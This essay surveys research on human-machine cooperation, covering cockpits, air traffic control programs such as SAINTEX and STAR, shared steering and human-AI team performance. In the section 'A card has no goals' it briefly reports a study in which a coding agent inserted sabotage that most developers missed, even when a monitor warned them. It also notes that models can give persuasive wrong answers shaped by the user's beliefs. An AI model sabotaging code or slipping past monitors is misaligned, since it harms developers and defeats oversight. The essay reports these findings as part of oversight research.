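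Giere, in *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems*, suggests keeping the wide unit of analysis but restricting agency to the humans in it. That seems the better position here, since the cockpit doesn't need a mind to get from 121,600 pounds to 128 knots. Engineers who treat a human and a machine as a joint cognitive system, one system that keeps a process under control, can also leave open whether that system has a mind.

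Researchers can measure how much an object contributes to memory. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) studies simple learning programs that search a simulated space for a hidden location. Suppose a program with capacity *C* reaches performance *P* when the space contains useful objects, such as a marked path. The program has externalised memory if no program of the same design, with capacity *C* or less, does as well in an identical space without the objects. The extra capacity needed to reach *P* without the objects is an upper bound on the memory they supplied. In the experiments, a marked shortest path had the clearest effect, and some other objects had none.

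### Language models with and without their cards

The choice of unit also affects how people judge language models, AI systems that produce text and increasingly act through software tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can gain abilities it lacks on its own when developers add a harness, the surrounding software that stores notes and runs tools. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, review this practice using an idea from the psychologist Donald Norman. A shopping list lets people recognise items instead of having to recall them, which is easier, but it doesn't enlarge their memory. Stored project notes and written procedures do the same for a model, and Zhou and colleagues argue that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from such additions. Their review does not experimentally separate these gains from those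 due to the models themselves, which were improving quickly over the same period.

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows what language models do without such support, although it does not use Hutchins's theory. It put 12 models in a simulated cockpit as the pilot not flying and gave them 73 emergency tasks, such as restarting an engine in flight. Each model tried each task three times. The best, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded without a safety violation in 72.6 percent of runs, but succeeded all three times on only 53.4 percent of tasks. In two-thirds of all failed runs, the model achieved the critical goals but left something else undone. Models also skipped steps they had carried out in other runs of the same task.

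Yuan and colleagues had withheld the emergency procedures and any checklist, so they were in effect testing a pilot without cards. Based on Hutchins's analysis, one would expect inconsistent omissions under those conditions. Repeating the test with a checklist on display would show how many of the failures were due to its absence.

Other researchers apply the theory to the person and the model together. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026) criticises chat windows because the conversation scrolls past, leaving the user like a pilot who hears the speeds spoken but has no posted card to check. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed an alternative explicitly modelled on a cockpit. Their system invites speakers to a seminar series by email. An AI agent, a system that carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction, tracks who has replied. A dashboard shows the state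 of the invitations, and the user can edit the written policies that guide the agent, much as airlines revise checklists. When a reply falls outside the policies, the agent stops and asks the user.

Ten people used the system over two days with simulated speakers. Their average rating of how much they relied on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7. Their comfort with letting it send emails as well as draft them rose from roughly 3 to 4.3, still far below their comfort with drafting alone. Comfort with letting it send emails hardly changed when the email asked a speaker to clarify something. Two organisers then used the system for three real events and kept the right to approve every action.

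No comparison group used a version without the cockpit-inspired parts, so the study cannot show that these parts caused the change. It also measured comfort, which people can feel without good reason. In a separate test on 100 scenarios, the system was right 93 percent of the time about whether to consult the user, so a user who trusted it to always ask would sometimes be wrong.

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, draw on Hutchins's account of the cockpit and the theory of supervisory control to help developers manage several coding agents at once. They gave 16 developers short programming tasks with and without an interface for planning the work and seeing which agent needed attention. With the interface, the developers completed tasks at a 63 percent higher rate, but neither their sense of control nor their reported success in redirecting the agents improved significantly.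 A pilot can judge the speed from a needle and a marker, but a developer who sees on a dashboard that an agent has finished still doesn't know whether the code is right.

### A card has no goals

A speed card can be wrong because of a misprint or because someone opened the booklet to the wrong page. But it has no goals, so it cannot mislead anyone on purpose. Its errors do not depend on who is checking, and it never produces a persuasive reason for a wrong speed. The cockpit's cross-checks are based on these assumptions.

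A language model can give a wrong answer with a convincing explanation, and its answer may depend on what the user seems to believe. *From Consumption to Reflection* (2026) counts language models as partners in a cognitive system but denies that they have goals. It also warns that a person and a model can reinforce biases they share. Their agreement is then weak evidence, like agreement between two dials that display the same computer's result.

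Deliberate deception is harder still to catch. *ParallelPilot* cites an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56 percent accepted the malicious code. Hutchins's method would show where the warning appeared and who could see it, but it was not designed for a component that may pursue a different goal from the crew's.

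## Air traffic control and driving: experiments in cooperative control

Jean-Michel Hoc, a French psychologist, developed a theory of cooperation for machines that have goals, unlike the instruments in Hutchins's cockpit. These machines have goals only in the sense that a program can work towards one outcome while its user works towards another. From the late 1980s, engineers at the University of Valenciennes built such programs for air traffic control and tested them in simulators, partly with Hoc. Car engineers face the same problem when a driver and a motor turn the same steering wheel.

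### When two agents cooperate

Debernard, Guiost and colleagues (2009), in *Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems*, start from Hoc's definition, which sets two minimal conditions for cooperation. Each agent pursues goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures. Each also tries to manage this interference to make the other's activities, or the common task if there is one, easier.

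Interference includes help as well as harm. A controller interferes with a colleague's traffic by moving an aircraft either out of the colleague's way or into it. To cooperate, agents do not need a common overall goal, but they have to manage their effects on each other. The Durham fillers who left coal for the pullers to clear interfered with the pullers' work but did nothing to manage that interference, so they were not cooperating in this sense.

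Hoc added that the symmetry of the definition can be only partly satisfied, because the definition asks the same of both agents and a machine can rarely do its part. To avoid upsetting a controller's plan, a program has to know the plan, and controllers keep much of it in their heads. In 2009, Debernard and colleagues also thought it very difficult to build a machine that could really negotiate, because two controllers can settle a disagreement with a few words of explanation, whereas a program needs the explanation spelled out in operational terms. Language models have since made brief explanations much easier for machines to handle, but no program can allow for an intention that nobody has expressed.

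In practice, the human usually manages most of the interference. The Valenciennes engineers distinguish an agent's know-how, its ability to do the job, from its "know-how-to-cooperate", its ability to do the job while taking account of another agent. A program can be very good at the job yet have almost no know-how-to-cooperate.

### Three levels and a shared picture

Hoc divided cooperation into three levels, all of which occur in air traffic control. A busy sector of airspace usually has two controllers. The planning controller coordinates with neighbouring sectors and looks for future conflicts, in which two aircraft would come too close. The radar controller resolves these conflicts by instructing pilots.

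| Level | What the agents do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Deal with interference as it arises | A radar controller sees a program bring one aircraft down through the height another is about to reach, and stops the other's climb early |
| Planning | Agree on the situation, the goals, the plan and who does what | The planning controller points out that three aircraft will meet in 15 minutes and suggests turning one behind the others |
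| Meta-level | Build up knowledge of each other and of how they work together | The radar controller has learned that the program changes heights but never headings, and keeps any flight that needs a turn |

Cooperation in planning depends on a common frame of reference, a shared picture of the situation, goals, plans and division of work that the cooperating agents keep up to date. Guiost, Debernard and colleagues, in *Towards a Multi-sector cooperation in Air-Traffic Control supported by a Meta-Common Workspace*, explain that controllers build this picture mainly by talking. To keep their conversations short, each also guesses what the other has in mind, and these guesses are sometimes partly wrong.

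Debernard and colleagues listed what the picture contains: information, problems, strategies, solutions and commands. The positions of two aircraft are information, and a coming conflict between them is a problem. "Turn one behind the other" is a strategy. It becomes a solution when someone adds a heading and a time, and a command when a pilot receives it.

To see how controllers maintain this picture, the engineers put six teams of professional controllers in a simulator. Each team had one planning controller and two radar controllers. The radar controllers worked the same traffic, but each could instruct only their own aircraft, so they had to cooperate on conflicts between aircraft. The engineers coded what the two radar controllers told each other. In 58 percent of the exchanges, one volunteered information, while requests made up 15 percent. When their pictures differed, a controller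 imposed their own view in 58 percent of cases, accepted the other's in 19 percent, and negotiated in 23 percent, mostly about strategy.

A machine that only answers questions would therefore miss most of what keeps a human team coordinated. Timing seemed to matter too. One team communicated a lot early and had few clashes later. Another said little until the aircraft were closer together, and then had to resolve its disagreements in the most dangerous minutes. Two teams are too few to establish this pattern.

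### A program that resolved conflicts by itself

Rising traffic created the case for giving controllers a machine partner. When a sector became too busy, a control centre would split it in two. In *Cooperation between humans and machines*, Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues (1996) explained that this could not go on, because smaller sectors mean more handovers between controllers and less room to resolve a conflict. They proposed active assistance instead, with a computer that would take over some of the control tasks.

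Their method was dynamic task allocation, in which people or software decide during the work who takes each task, depending on how busy the human is. Designers who follow Fitts's list instead settle the division in advance. The human shared the work with SAINTEX, a program that could detect and resolve a conflict between two aircraft and send the instructions, provided no third aircraft was in the way.

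In one large simulator experiment, a radar controller, a planning controller and SAINTEX worked under three conditions:

- The controllers had no assistance.
- The two controllers decided which conflicts to give to SAINTEX.
- SAINTEX proposed an allocation, and the planning controller could change it.

The researchers recorded what the controllers said and analysed the thinking behind it in detail. The more assistance the controllers had, the further they planned ahead and the more easily they cooperated with each other. The researchers suggested two reasons: the program had reduced the controllers' workload and given them more shared information to look at. Debernard and colleagues note that the controllers and SAINTEX could mark important items, especially conflicts, on the radar display, so the two controllers didn't need to talk constantly.

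The experiment could not separate these explanations, because the workload and the shared display both changed along with the assistance. The two assisted conditions also differed in who made the final decision. When SAINTEX proposed the allocation, the planning controller alone decided, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the proposals and how much from having one person in charge of them.

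The more responsible the controllers felt for the allocation, the more they criticised how the machine worked. A machine that makes the first proposal may save effort partly by making people less critical. But the researchers measured criticism, not errors, so they did not show that the less critical controllers missed anything.

Across the simulator studies, Debernard and colleagues found that controllers had limited trust in SAINTEX and wanted to be able to take conflicts back from it. Their complaint was reasonable, because SAINTEX treated a conflict as involving only two aircraft, while a controller might want to include a third because of what would happen next. In such cases, the program carried out a sound solution to a problem the controller would have defined differently. SAINTEX had know-how, but the controllers had no way to give it their plan.

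### A workspace for people and program

The engineers responded by making part of the common frame of reference visible. Their next system, AMANDA, gave both controllers a second screen, the common workspace, which showed problems, strategies and solutions. A new program, STAR, read from and wrote to the workspace.

A controller groups the aircraft that belong to one problem into a "cluster" and then enters a strategy, such as turning one flight behind another. STAR works out a precise route that carries out the strategy. If this route would bring the flight too close to another aircraft, STAR adds that aircraft to the cluster as a warning. The controller can accept the route, change the strategy or tell STAR to ignore the extra aircraft. If the controller delegates the solution, STAR sends the instructions at the right time.

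Unlike in the earlier arrangement, the human now supplies the strategy and the machine fills in the details. The cooperation is also somewhat more symmetrical, because STAR can respond to at least the intentions the controllers have entered.

Three pairs of professional controllers tested the system for two days each. After training, each pair worked three 45-minute scenarios with 36 to 42 aircraft, twice the normal traffic. The engineers compared three ways of working:

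| | Who defined the strategy | STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Situation A | The controllers, using the workspace alone | Off |
| Situation B | The planning controller; the radar controller could change it | On |
| Situation C | The radar controller | On |

The engineers measured fuel use, recorded every action on the aircraft and the workspace, and asked the controllers to rate their workload with a standard questionnaire. Controllers rated their workload significantly higher in C than in A, while their ratings for B did not differ significantly from either. The radar controller was also busier in C than in A, so using the program took that controller more effort than it saved. Someone had to describe each problem and strategy to the program, and in C the radar controller did much of this despite having the least time to spare.

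Debernard and colleagues concluded that B was the best arrangement. In B, the planning controller prepared the problems, and the radar controller judged STAR's solution and decided whether to delegate it. That seems sensible, although B's advantage was that it spread the work more evenly. Fuel use was lowest with STAR off, by 1 to 2 percent in two-thirds of cases. STAR kept aircraft at least 12 nautical miles apart instead of the standard 6, so it sent them on longer detours.

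The same caution affected delegation. In B and C, the controllers attached a strategy or a timed instruction to 75 percent of the clusters and delegated 63 percent of these. But they left only 24 percent of the delegated clusters entirely to STAR. Often they let it turn an aircraft away from a conflict, then sent the aircraft back to its route themselves because STAR would have waited longer. Debernard and colleagues took this as evidence that the controllers were still monitoring the traffic properly. It also suggests that a shared picture does not lead people to delegate fully when their safety margins differ from the program's.

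Guiost and colleagues report that the simulator's conflict alert never went off, despite the doubled traffic. This is encouraging, but the engineers did not test the same controllers at the same traffic level without the workspace, which was on even in situation A. There may have been no alerts because of the workspace, the skill of the six professionals, or scenarios that were easier than one would expect from the number of aircraft. The controllers also found the interface awkward, and Debernard and colleagues acknowledged that three pairs were too few for reliable statistics.

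### Two forces on one steering wheel

Controllers and STAR took turns, with one proposing and the other accepting or changing the proposal. A driver and a lane-keeping system can act on a car at the same moment. In this form of shared control, a motor applies a twisting force, or torque, to the steering wheel while the driver holds it. The torques simply add:

total torque = driver's torque + automation's torque

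A simple model shows what this means for the car. Suppose the driver and the automation each act like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle they want. Call the stiffness of the driver's spring *D* and that of the automation's spring *A*. Ignoring friction and the forces from the tyres, the wheel settles where the two torques cancel out:

wheel angle = (*D* × driver's angle + *A* × automation's angle) ÷ (*D* + *A*)

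Suppose the driver wants to turn the wheel 10 degrees left to pass a cyclist, while the automation is set to hold it at 0 to stay in the lane. If the driver's stiffness *D* is 0.4 newton metres per degree and the automation's stiffness *A* is 0.1, the wheel settles at 8 degrees, where the driver pulls left with 0.8 newton metres and the motor pulls right equally hard. If the two stiffnesses are swapped, the wheel settles at only 2 degrees. To get back to 8, the driver would have to stiffen their arms until *D* reached 1.6 and hold 3.2 newton metres, four times as much as before.

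The ratio of stiffnesses determines who has more authority. The driver can change it by gripping harder or letting go, and designers can change it too. H-Mode, an experimental scheme inspired by the way a rider handles a horse, has a "tight rein" setting that gives the human about 80 percent of the control and a "loose rein" setting that gives the human about 20 percent. In a third setting, the car steers alone.

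An advantage of sharing the wheel is that the driver can feel how the automation is steering. In traded control, the two take turns, and the driver cannot feel this while the automation steers. Researchers on automated driving have found that people who have been supervising need time to take over. They spend part of that time moving their hands and feet back to the controls, but most of it working out what is happening on the road.

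A driver who already has both hands on a moving wheel should need less time to take over, but a driver who holds it loosely while looking at a phone may not, because they can feel the wheel pull without knowing why. Handing control to the machine can also be the better choice when the human is too slow. The Valenciennes laboratory worked on this case too, and *Cooperating with an Assistance Tool for Safe Driving* describes a system meant to take full control of a car to avoid an accident.

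Adding the driver's and the automation's steering forces can also cause a collision. If the driver steers 10 degrees left to avoid an obstacle and the automation steers 10 degrees right with equal stiffness, the wheel stays at 0 and the car hits the obstacle, though either plan would have worked alone. The steering wheel averages the two plans, but the driver and the automation need to agree on one side.

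The engineer Frank Flemisch and colleagues from research on shared control and on cooperation proposed a framework that relates the two. It divides a task into three layers, which in driving are navigation (choosing the route), guidance (choosing the next manoeuvre) and control (moving the wheel and pedals). Shared control takes place mainly at the control layer. Cooperation covers all three, plus a fourth layer that spans the others, where the partners communicate about the cooperation itself, such as who should be steering. Flemisch and colleagues compare cooperation to a spear held by two partners, with shared control as the tip, which works well only if the partners also agree on where to point the spear.

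The framework allows control to be divided differently at different layers. A satellite navigation system may choose the route, the driver may choose when to overtake, and both may turn the wheel. Supervisory control counts as a special form of traded control, because the human does not act on the task until taking over. Control can also be shared without much cooperation, as the obstacle example shows.

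Hoc's levels fit this reasonably well. His cooperation in action resembles shared control, and his meta-level resembles the fourth layer. The framework is better for describing arrangements than for choosing between them, though. It explains why a driver and a car should agree on a manoeuvre before they both act, but an engineer can't use it to decide how stiff to make the motor, or whether a given driver would be safer sharing control or handing it over.

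### Giving the machine whole flights

In air traffic control, people can trade control with a program one aircraft at a time. In *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, de Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) argue that this is better than automating one function after another for every aircraft. A controller who has to check a program's proposed solution may repeat the whole analysis and save no time. As the program improves, the controller also becomes a supervisor with little to do, and loses skill and awareness. De Rooij and colleagues suggest giving the program full control of some flights and leaving the human to do the complete job for the rest.

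Six professional controllers from the Maastricht centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Low Countries and part of Germany, tried this in a simulator. Each worked alone for 95 minutes with 15 to 30 aircraft at a time. Coloured labels suggested whether the controller or the automation should take each flight, based on how much it had to climb or descend, on which part of the airspace it entered, or on a rule that gave all flights to one of the two. The controllers could ignore the suggestions and move flights back and forth as they liked.

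The program resolved conflicts between its own flights by changing their altitude, and it never turned an aircraft or gave it a shortcut. The controllers had to resolve any conflict between one of its flights and one of theirs, because the program had no information about their plans. This left one side of Hoc's second condition unmet.

Most of the controllers disregarded the suggestions. Overall, the controllers gave the program 77 percent of the flight time but still issued 51 percent of the instructions themselves. They took over many flights only briefly, sending them on a shortcut and giving them back, often within a minute. De Rooij and colleagues remark that they had hoped to avoid just this kind of monitoring and stepping in.

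Handing more flights to the program did not noticeably reduce the workload controllers reported during the run. But their workload was low throughout because the traffic was fairly light and the simulator had no radio calls, so the program had little to relieve. The simulation also left out wind and any delay in the pilots' responses. Most controllers found the program at least somewhat useful, but only one regarded working with it as teamwork.

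All six controllers paid less attention to the program's flights, even though they knew they were still responsible for them. Once, a controller was surprised by an alert about a conflict between their own flight and one of the program's. The program's flights had blue labels, and this one had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft". We can't tell from one incident how often this would happen, but it shows how parallel work can recreate, on a small scale, the supervision problem it was meant to solve.

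de Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, followed this up with a larger experiment on how to divide the flights. Fourteen Maastricht controllers each worked the same 25 minutes of real traffic over Belgium and Luxembourg twice. The program had roughly half the flights each time, and the controllers could not take any of them over. It could now give shortcuts and warn controllers of conflicts between its flights and theirs, but it still left those conflicts to them.

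In the flow-based division, the program took flights that needed little change of height, plus all traffic to and from Amsterdam. In the interaction-based division, de Rooij simulated the flights' paths in advance and gave those likely to come close to each other to the same side, either the human or the program, so that it could resolve the conflict alone. The two divisions compared as follows over the first 20 minutes.

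| | Flow-based | Interaction-based |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts, all controllers | 8 | 0 |
| Height instructions per controller | 33 | 41 |
| Controllers who disliked it a great deal | 5 | 0 |
| Human-controlled flights with a clearly shorter route than under the other division | 15 | 36 |

De Rooij left out the last five minutes because the flow-based division happened to give the controllers many more flights then. Reported workload differed significantly only in those minutes, so the experiment offers little evidence that either division is easier. The total distance flown also hardly differed. Nine of the 14 controllers preferred the interaction-based division, two preferred the flow-based one and three had no preference. The controllers also spent less of their effort checking pairs that included one of the program's flights, and more on pairs they controlled themselves.

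The difference in alerts is less decisive than it looks. It arose mainly because the program brought flights down towards Amsterdam too late, into the path of a flight under human control. The program did not include an agreement between neighbouring centres about where these aircraft must reach a given height. Under the interaction-based division, humans who knew the agreement handled the Amsterdam traffic. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from taking away the flights that the program handled badly, rather than from keeping interacting flights together. Repeating the experiment with the agreement built into the program would show how much of the advantage remains.

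The interaction-based division was also easier to arrange in an experiment than it would be in a control centre, because de Rooij could simulate the traffic beforehand. A working system would have to predict, as flights arrive, which ones will interact. Work on this continues at Delft University of Technology, including Verkade's (2026) *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control environment*.

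Still, the controllers gave more height instructions under the division they preferred. This fits Hoc's view that interference, more than the number of tasks, makes it difficult to work with another agent. The Valenciennes engineers tried to manage interference by giving people and programs more to share. De Rooij's division instead reduces how much they have to coordinate, which suits a machine with little ability to cooperate. Some interference remains because aircraft under different control fly in the same airspace.

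When such conflicts did occur, several controllers saw that the easiest solution was for the program to start a planned descent a little earlier. They wanted a way to prompt it to do this, but the simulator didn't provide one, so they turned their own aircraft instead.

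## The proposal to make machines team players

In the early 2000s, a group of American researchers argued that when people cannot redirect a program, as in the Maastricht simulator, designers should treat this as a failure of teamwork. They wanted machines that could be "team players". Their proposal grew out of an older idea that a human and a machine form one system and designers should judge them together.

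### Judging the human and the machine together

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed this idea in 1983. As Baxter explains in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, computers were making industrial systems more complex, and companies often introduced them badly. The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island was a prominent example of the resulting failures. Most models of operators were too simple to help because they treated people as processors that turn inputs into outputs.

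*Cognitive systems engineering* (1983, reprinted in 1999) defines a cognitive system as one that uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions. Operators have a picture of the machine they work with. The machine also contains an "image" of the operator, which consists of its designers' assumptions about its users. Hollnagel and Woods wanted designers to make this image fit how people actually think.

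In a chemical plant, an operator, an alarm display and an automatic valve might together form a joint cognitive system, which has to keep the process under control. If a pump fails, the system succeeds if the temperature stays within safe limits, whichever part keeps it there. The analyst sets the system's boundary to suit the question, and would include the maintenance crew to find out why the pump failed. Hollnagel and Woods were mainly interested in what the whole system achieves, whereas researchers who study distributed cognition follow information from one part to the next.

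By this standard, a machine that is usually right can still be part of a bad system. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, illustrated this with a hypothetical computer consultant of the kind AI engineers were then building. The consultant asks for data and presents a solution, which the user accepts or overrides. Its builders focused on making the solutions correct and left the user to gather data and filter out bad answers.

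The user is still responsible for the outcome but can only say yes or no. Woods feared that some users would find reasons to reject everything, while others would stop deciding for themselves because the consequences of a wrong override would be too serious for them. Filtering is also hard work. Woods quotes a complaint about circuit-design software that lays out a whole circuit but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer who has to finish the job doesn't know why the program placed anything where it did, and has to rethink the problem from the beginning.

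Woods concluded that the human and the machine together should perform better than either alone, and warned that a consultant of this kind might make the pair perform worse than the machine by itself.

### Ten challenges

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, wrote that users must be able to see what a machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it when they think it necessary. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, expanded these two requirements into ten. They started from four things people need when they act together: an agreement to cooperate, mutual predictability, mutual directability and common ground. The ten challenges describe what a machine would have to do to meet these needs.

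The agreement, which Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, is usually unspoken. Participants put aside some short-term aims for longer-term ones, such as every driver's interest in getting home safely, and they warn the others before dropping out. This is more than Hoc's definition of cooperation requires. A driver rushing someone to hospital might turn on the hazard lights to signal that the car will no longer follow the usual rules. A machine would similarly have to report that it is failing or about to fail. Each side also commits to limiting the effort that coordination takes. In the air traffic control experiments, the radar controllers made much of that effort themselves, because they had to describe each problem to STAR.

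Predictability requires a machine to model what its partners are doing and to make its own behaviour easy to anticipate. Airliners' flight management systems often failed at this, leaving pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Klein and colleagues wanted machines to show their targets, limits and upcoming actions. They also pointed out that the more software adapts to its user, the harder it may be to predict, and the user may become reluctant to adapt in return.

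A machine is directable if people can change what it does as conditions and priorities change. One method is to give it policies, which are explicit limits on its behaviour. If the machine performs badly, an operator can tighten these limits without rewriting code. Building a machine that can negotiate its goals is harder. Planning software in 2004 typically took in a set of goals and returned a complete plan, whereas people working together treat their plans as provisional and keep revising them.

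Common ground is the shared knowledge and assumptions that let participants understand each other's signals, much like Hoc's common frame of reference. During an army exercise, Klein and colleagues saw a brigade commander telephone a staff member to ask whether they had noticed a new event on the shared display. Everyone could see the event on the display, but the commander couldn't tell from it who had noticed. Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot may compensate silently until it nears the limit of its authority, and the crew then has to take over late and unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but it tends to go off either too early or too late.

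Klein and colleagues argued from examples like these and reported no experiment in which a machine that met the challenges improved a team's results. They thought that no machine, then or in the near future, could fully enter into the compact, and that at best one might join a team as a young child or a novice does.

Several of the challenges are much easier now that language models can interpret a vague request, describe a plan and suggest a different goal. The compact remains difficult because an AI agent can easily say it will report any trouble and then fail to detect it or report it.

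### Working out who needs what from whom

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, tried to turn these requirements into something engineers could build from. Designers usually ask whether a machine can do a task without help. In coactive design, they also ask how the human and the machine could help each other. A dependency is "hard" if the job cannot go ahead without the help, and "soft" if the help only makes the job quicker or more reliable. The pharmacy technicians' habit of querying strange doses met a soft dependency, which helps explain why nobody noticed when the robot ended it.

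Help can create new dependencies too. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to avoid obstacles now needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

To apply the method, designers break a job into steps. For each step, they rate how well one party can perform it and how much the other could contribute. They then decide which kinds of help to support and work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.

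Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which teams operated a simulated humanoid robot. The connection delayed signals by at least half a second. One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. The table shows part of their analysis in simplified form.

| Step | Robot's ability | What the operator can add | What the design needs |
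|---|---|---|---|
| Keep balance while walking | Must manage alone | Almost nothing, because of the delay | A very reliable walking program |
| Recognise the hose | None | Everything; people find it easy | Video for the operator, and a way to mark the hose's position for the robot |
| Position the hand | Good but not fully reliable | Better reliability | A preview of the arm's movement that the operator can adjust |
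| Check the grip | None | Everything | A view from the side, since the hand hides the hose, and a pause before the next step |

The team learned the value of the last row after first leaving it out. They began by automating the grasp as a fixed script, which gave the operator no chance to check the grip, and it kept failing. They then let the operator step through the script and preview each action, but any failure still meant starting again. In the version they took to the competition, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. Over five runs of the hose task, the team used 50 scripts. Only half ran without intervention, and eight failed, but the team recovered from every failure.

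The team won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. Each team had its own software and operators, so the result can't show how much of the lead came from the method. The way the operators controlled the arm is more persuasive evidence. They gave 99 percent of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm into place, but the team would have failed three of the five runs without the remaining 1 percent, in which they moved single joints directly.

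De Winter and Dodou had complained that ideas about partnership seldom help an engineer decide whether to automate something. The table partly addresses this complaint by showing that, in 2013, automation was the only choice for balance and a poor one for checking the grip. A robot with better vision would change the grip entry, so designers have to redo the analysis as machines improve. Johnson and colleagues also admit that choosing a mechanism to meet each need remains more art than science.

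### Is a machine a teammate?

Critics of the language of teamwork disagree about what kind of agent a machine is. The sociologists who developed actor-network theory in the 1980s, including Michel Callon and Bruno Latour, describe humans and nonhumans in the same terms and count anything that changes what others do as an actor. In one of Latour's examples, a hotel manager keeps asking guests to leave their keys at the desk, without enough success. The manager then attaches a heavy weight to each key, and most guests hand them in.

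The best argument for this approach is that an investigator who assumes that only people act will miss causes like the weight. Callon and Latour could use the same vocabulary for people and things without supposing that a weight has intentions, because the vocabulary is a rule for describing events. It would have helped someone notice what changed in the pharmacy when the robot took over the shelves. It is less useful to a designer, who has to know that a guest, unlike a weight, can negotiate.

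Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, stressed this asymmetry. For the 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman filmed people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. A person watching could hear the users' questions and see their confusion, but the system could register only the few actions that changed the machine's state, such as pressing a button. If a mistaken action happened to fit the expected sequence, the system carried on with instructions for a job the users weren't doing. Calling both sides partners in a conversation would hide why the conversation failed. Klein and colleagues acknowledged a similar argument by Charles Billings and Woods, that unequal abilities to coordinate will always make human-machine teams hard to design.

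Language models have narrowed this gap because they can interpret users' questions. But if a developer and a colleague change their plan over lunch and don't tell their AI agent, it keeps following the old one.

Some human factors researchers reject the word "teammate." Xu (2025) reports in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* that Ben Shneiderman and others worry the metaphor could lead developers to build systems that people cannot control. Responsibility is a strong argument for their view. A machine can't answer for a mistake as a human teammate can, so people who treat it as a colleague may hand over decisions for which they will still be blamed. Xu accepts the idea of collaboration but insists that humans keep the leading role and make the final decision.

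Research on human-AI teams gives the critics some support. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), in *AI-teaming*, find that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust, and that trust tends to decline because people overestimate the AI at first. But these findings concern the effects of adding a machine to a team, and don't show that calling it a teammate does harm. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same system and calling it a tool in one group and a teammate in the other.

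Defenders can reply that "team player" was a standard for design. Christoffersen and Woods asked for a machine whose behaviour people can see and redirect, which is also what the critics want. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, call the debate over tools and teammates "quite sterile" and prefer "sidekick". The choice of word seems less important than who has the final say, on which Xu's position is clear. There is now a good deal of evidence on how well people perform when they have the final say.

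### Do pairs beat the better partner?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested Woods's standard on a large scale. Their meta-analysis statistically combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They report the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

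Human-AI pairs generally did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The second comparison slightly understates how well the pairs did. When two partners are about equally good, chance helps decide which one scores higher in a given experiment, and this inflates the score the pair has to beat.

Performance depended on the type of task. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone in decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), but did better in creation tasks, such as writing or making images (*g* = 0.19). With only 34 results, the gain in creation tasks could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

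Whether the human or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. Pairs outperformed both partners when the human was stronger (*g* = 0.46) but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was 73 percent accurate on each task. People identified birds in photographs with 81 percent accuracy on their own and 90 percent with the AI's help. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy on their own and 69 percent with help, which was still less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. In more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much like the user of Woods's consultant.

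These experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. The results may have been starting to change, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss compared with the better partner. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data.

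| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair against the human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the last comparison | 370 | 171 |

The margins of error of −0.23 and −0.35 overlap, so pairs haven't necessarily become worse. Most of the 420 papers never tested the AI alone, and leaving out the outliers shrinks the new figure to −0.20. Still, there is no sign that better AI has solved the problem by itself. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so it probably covers few experiments with the strongest models of 2026. If the 2024 pattern holds, those models will make the loss more common, because they outperform their human partners at more tasks.

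Changing how people and AI work together may help more than changing the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, though only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance. Giving people feedback may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and found that most experiments never told participants whether their answers had been right. When participants did get this feedback, AI explanations were associated with pairs outperforming the better of the human or the AI alone, whereas without feedback they were associated with pairs doing worse. This is plausible, because people need to find out how often explanations are wrong to learn when to trust them. Both findings are tentative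 because the experiments being compared may also have differed in other ways.

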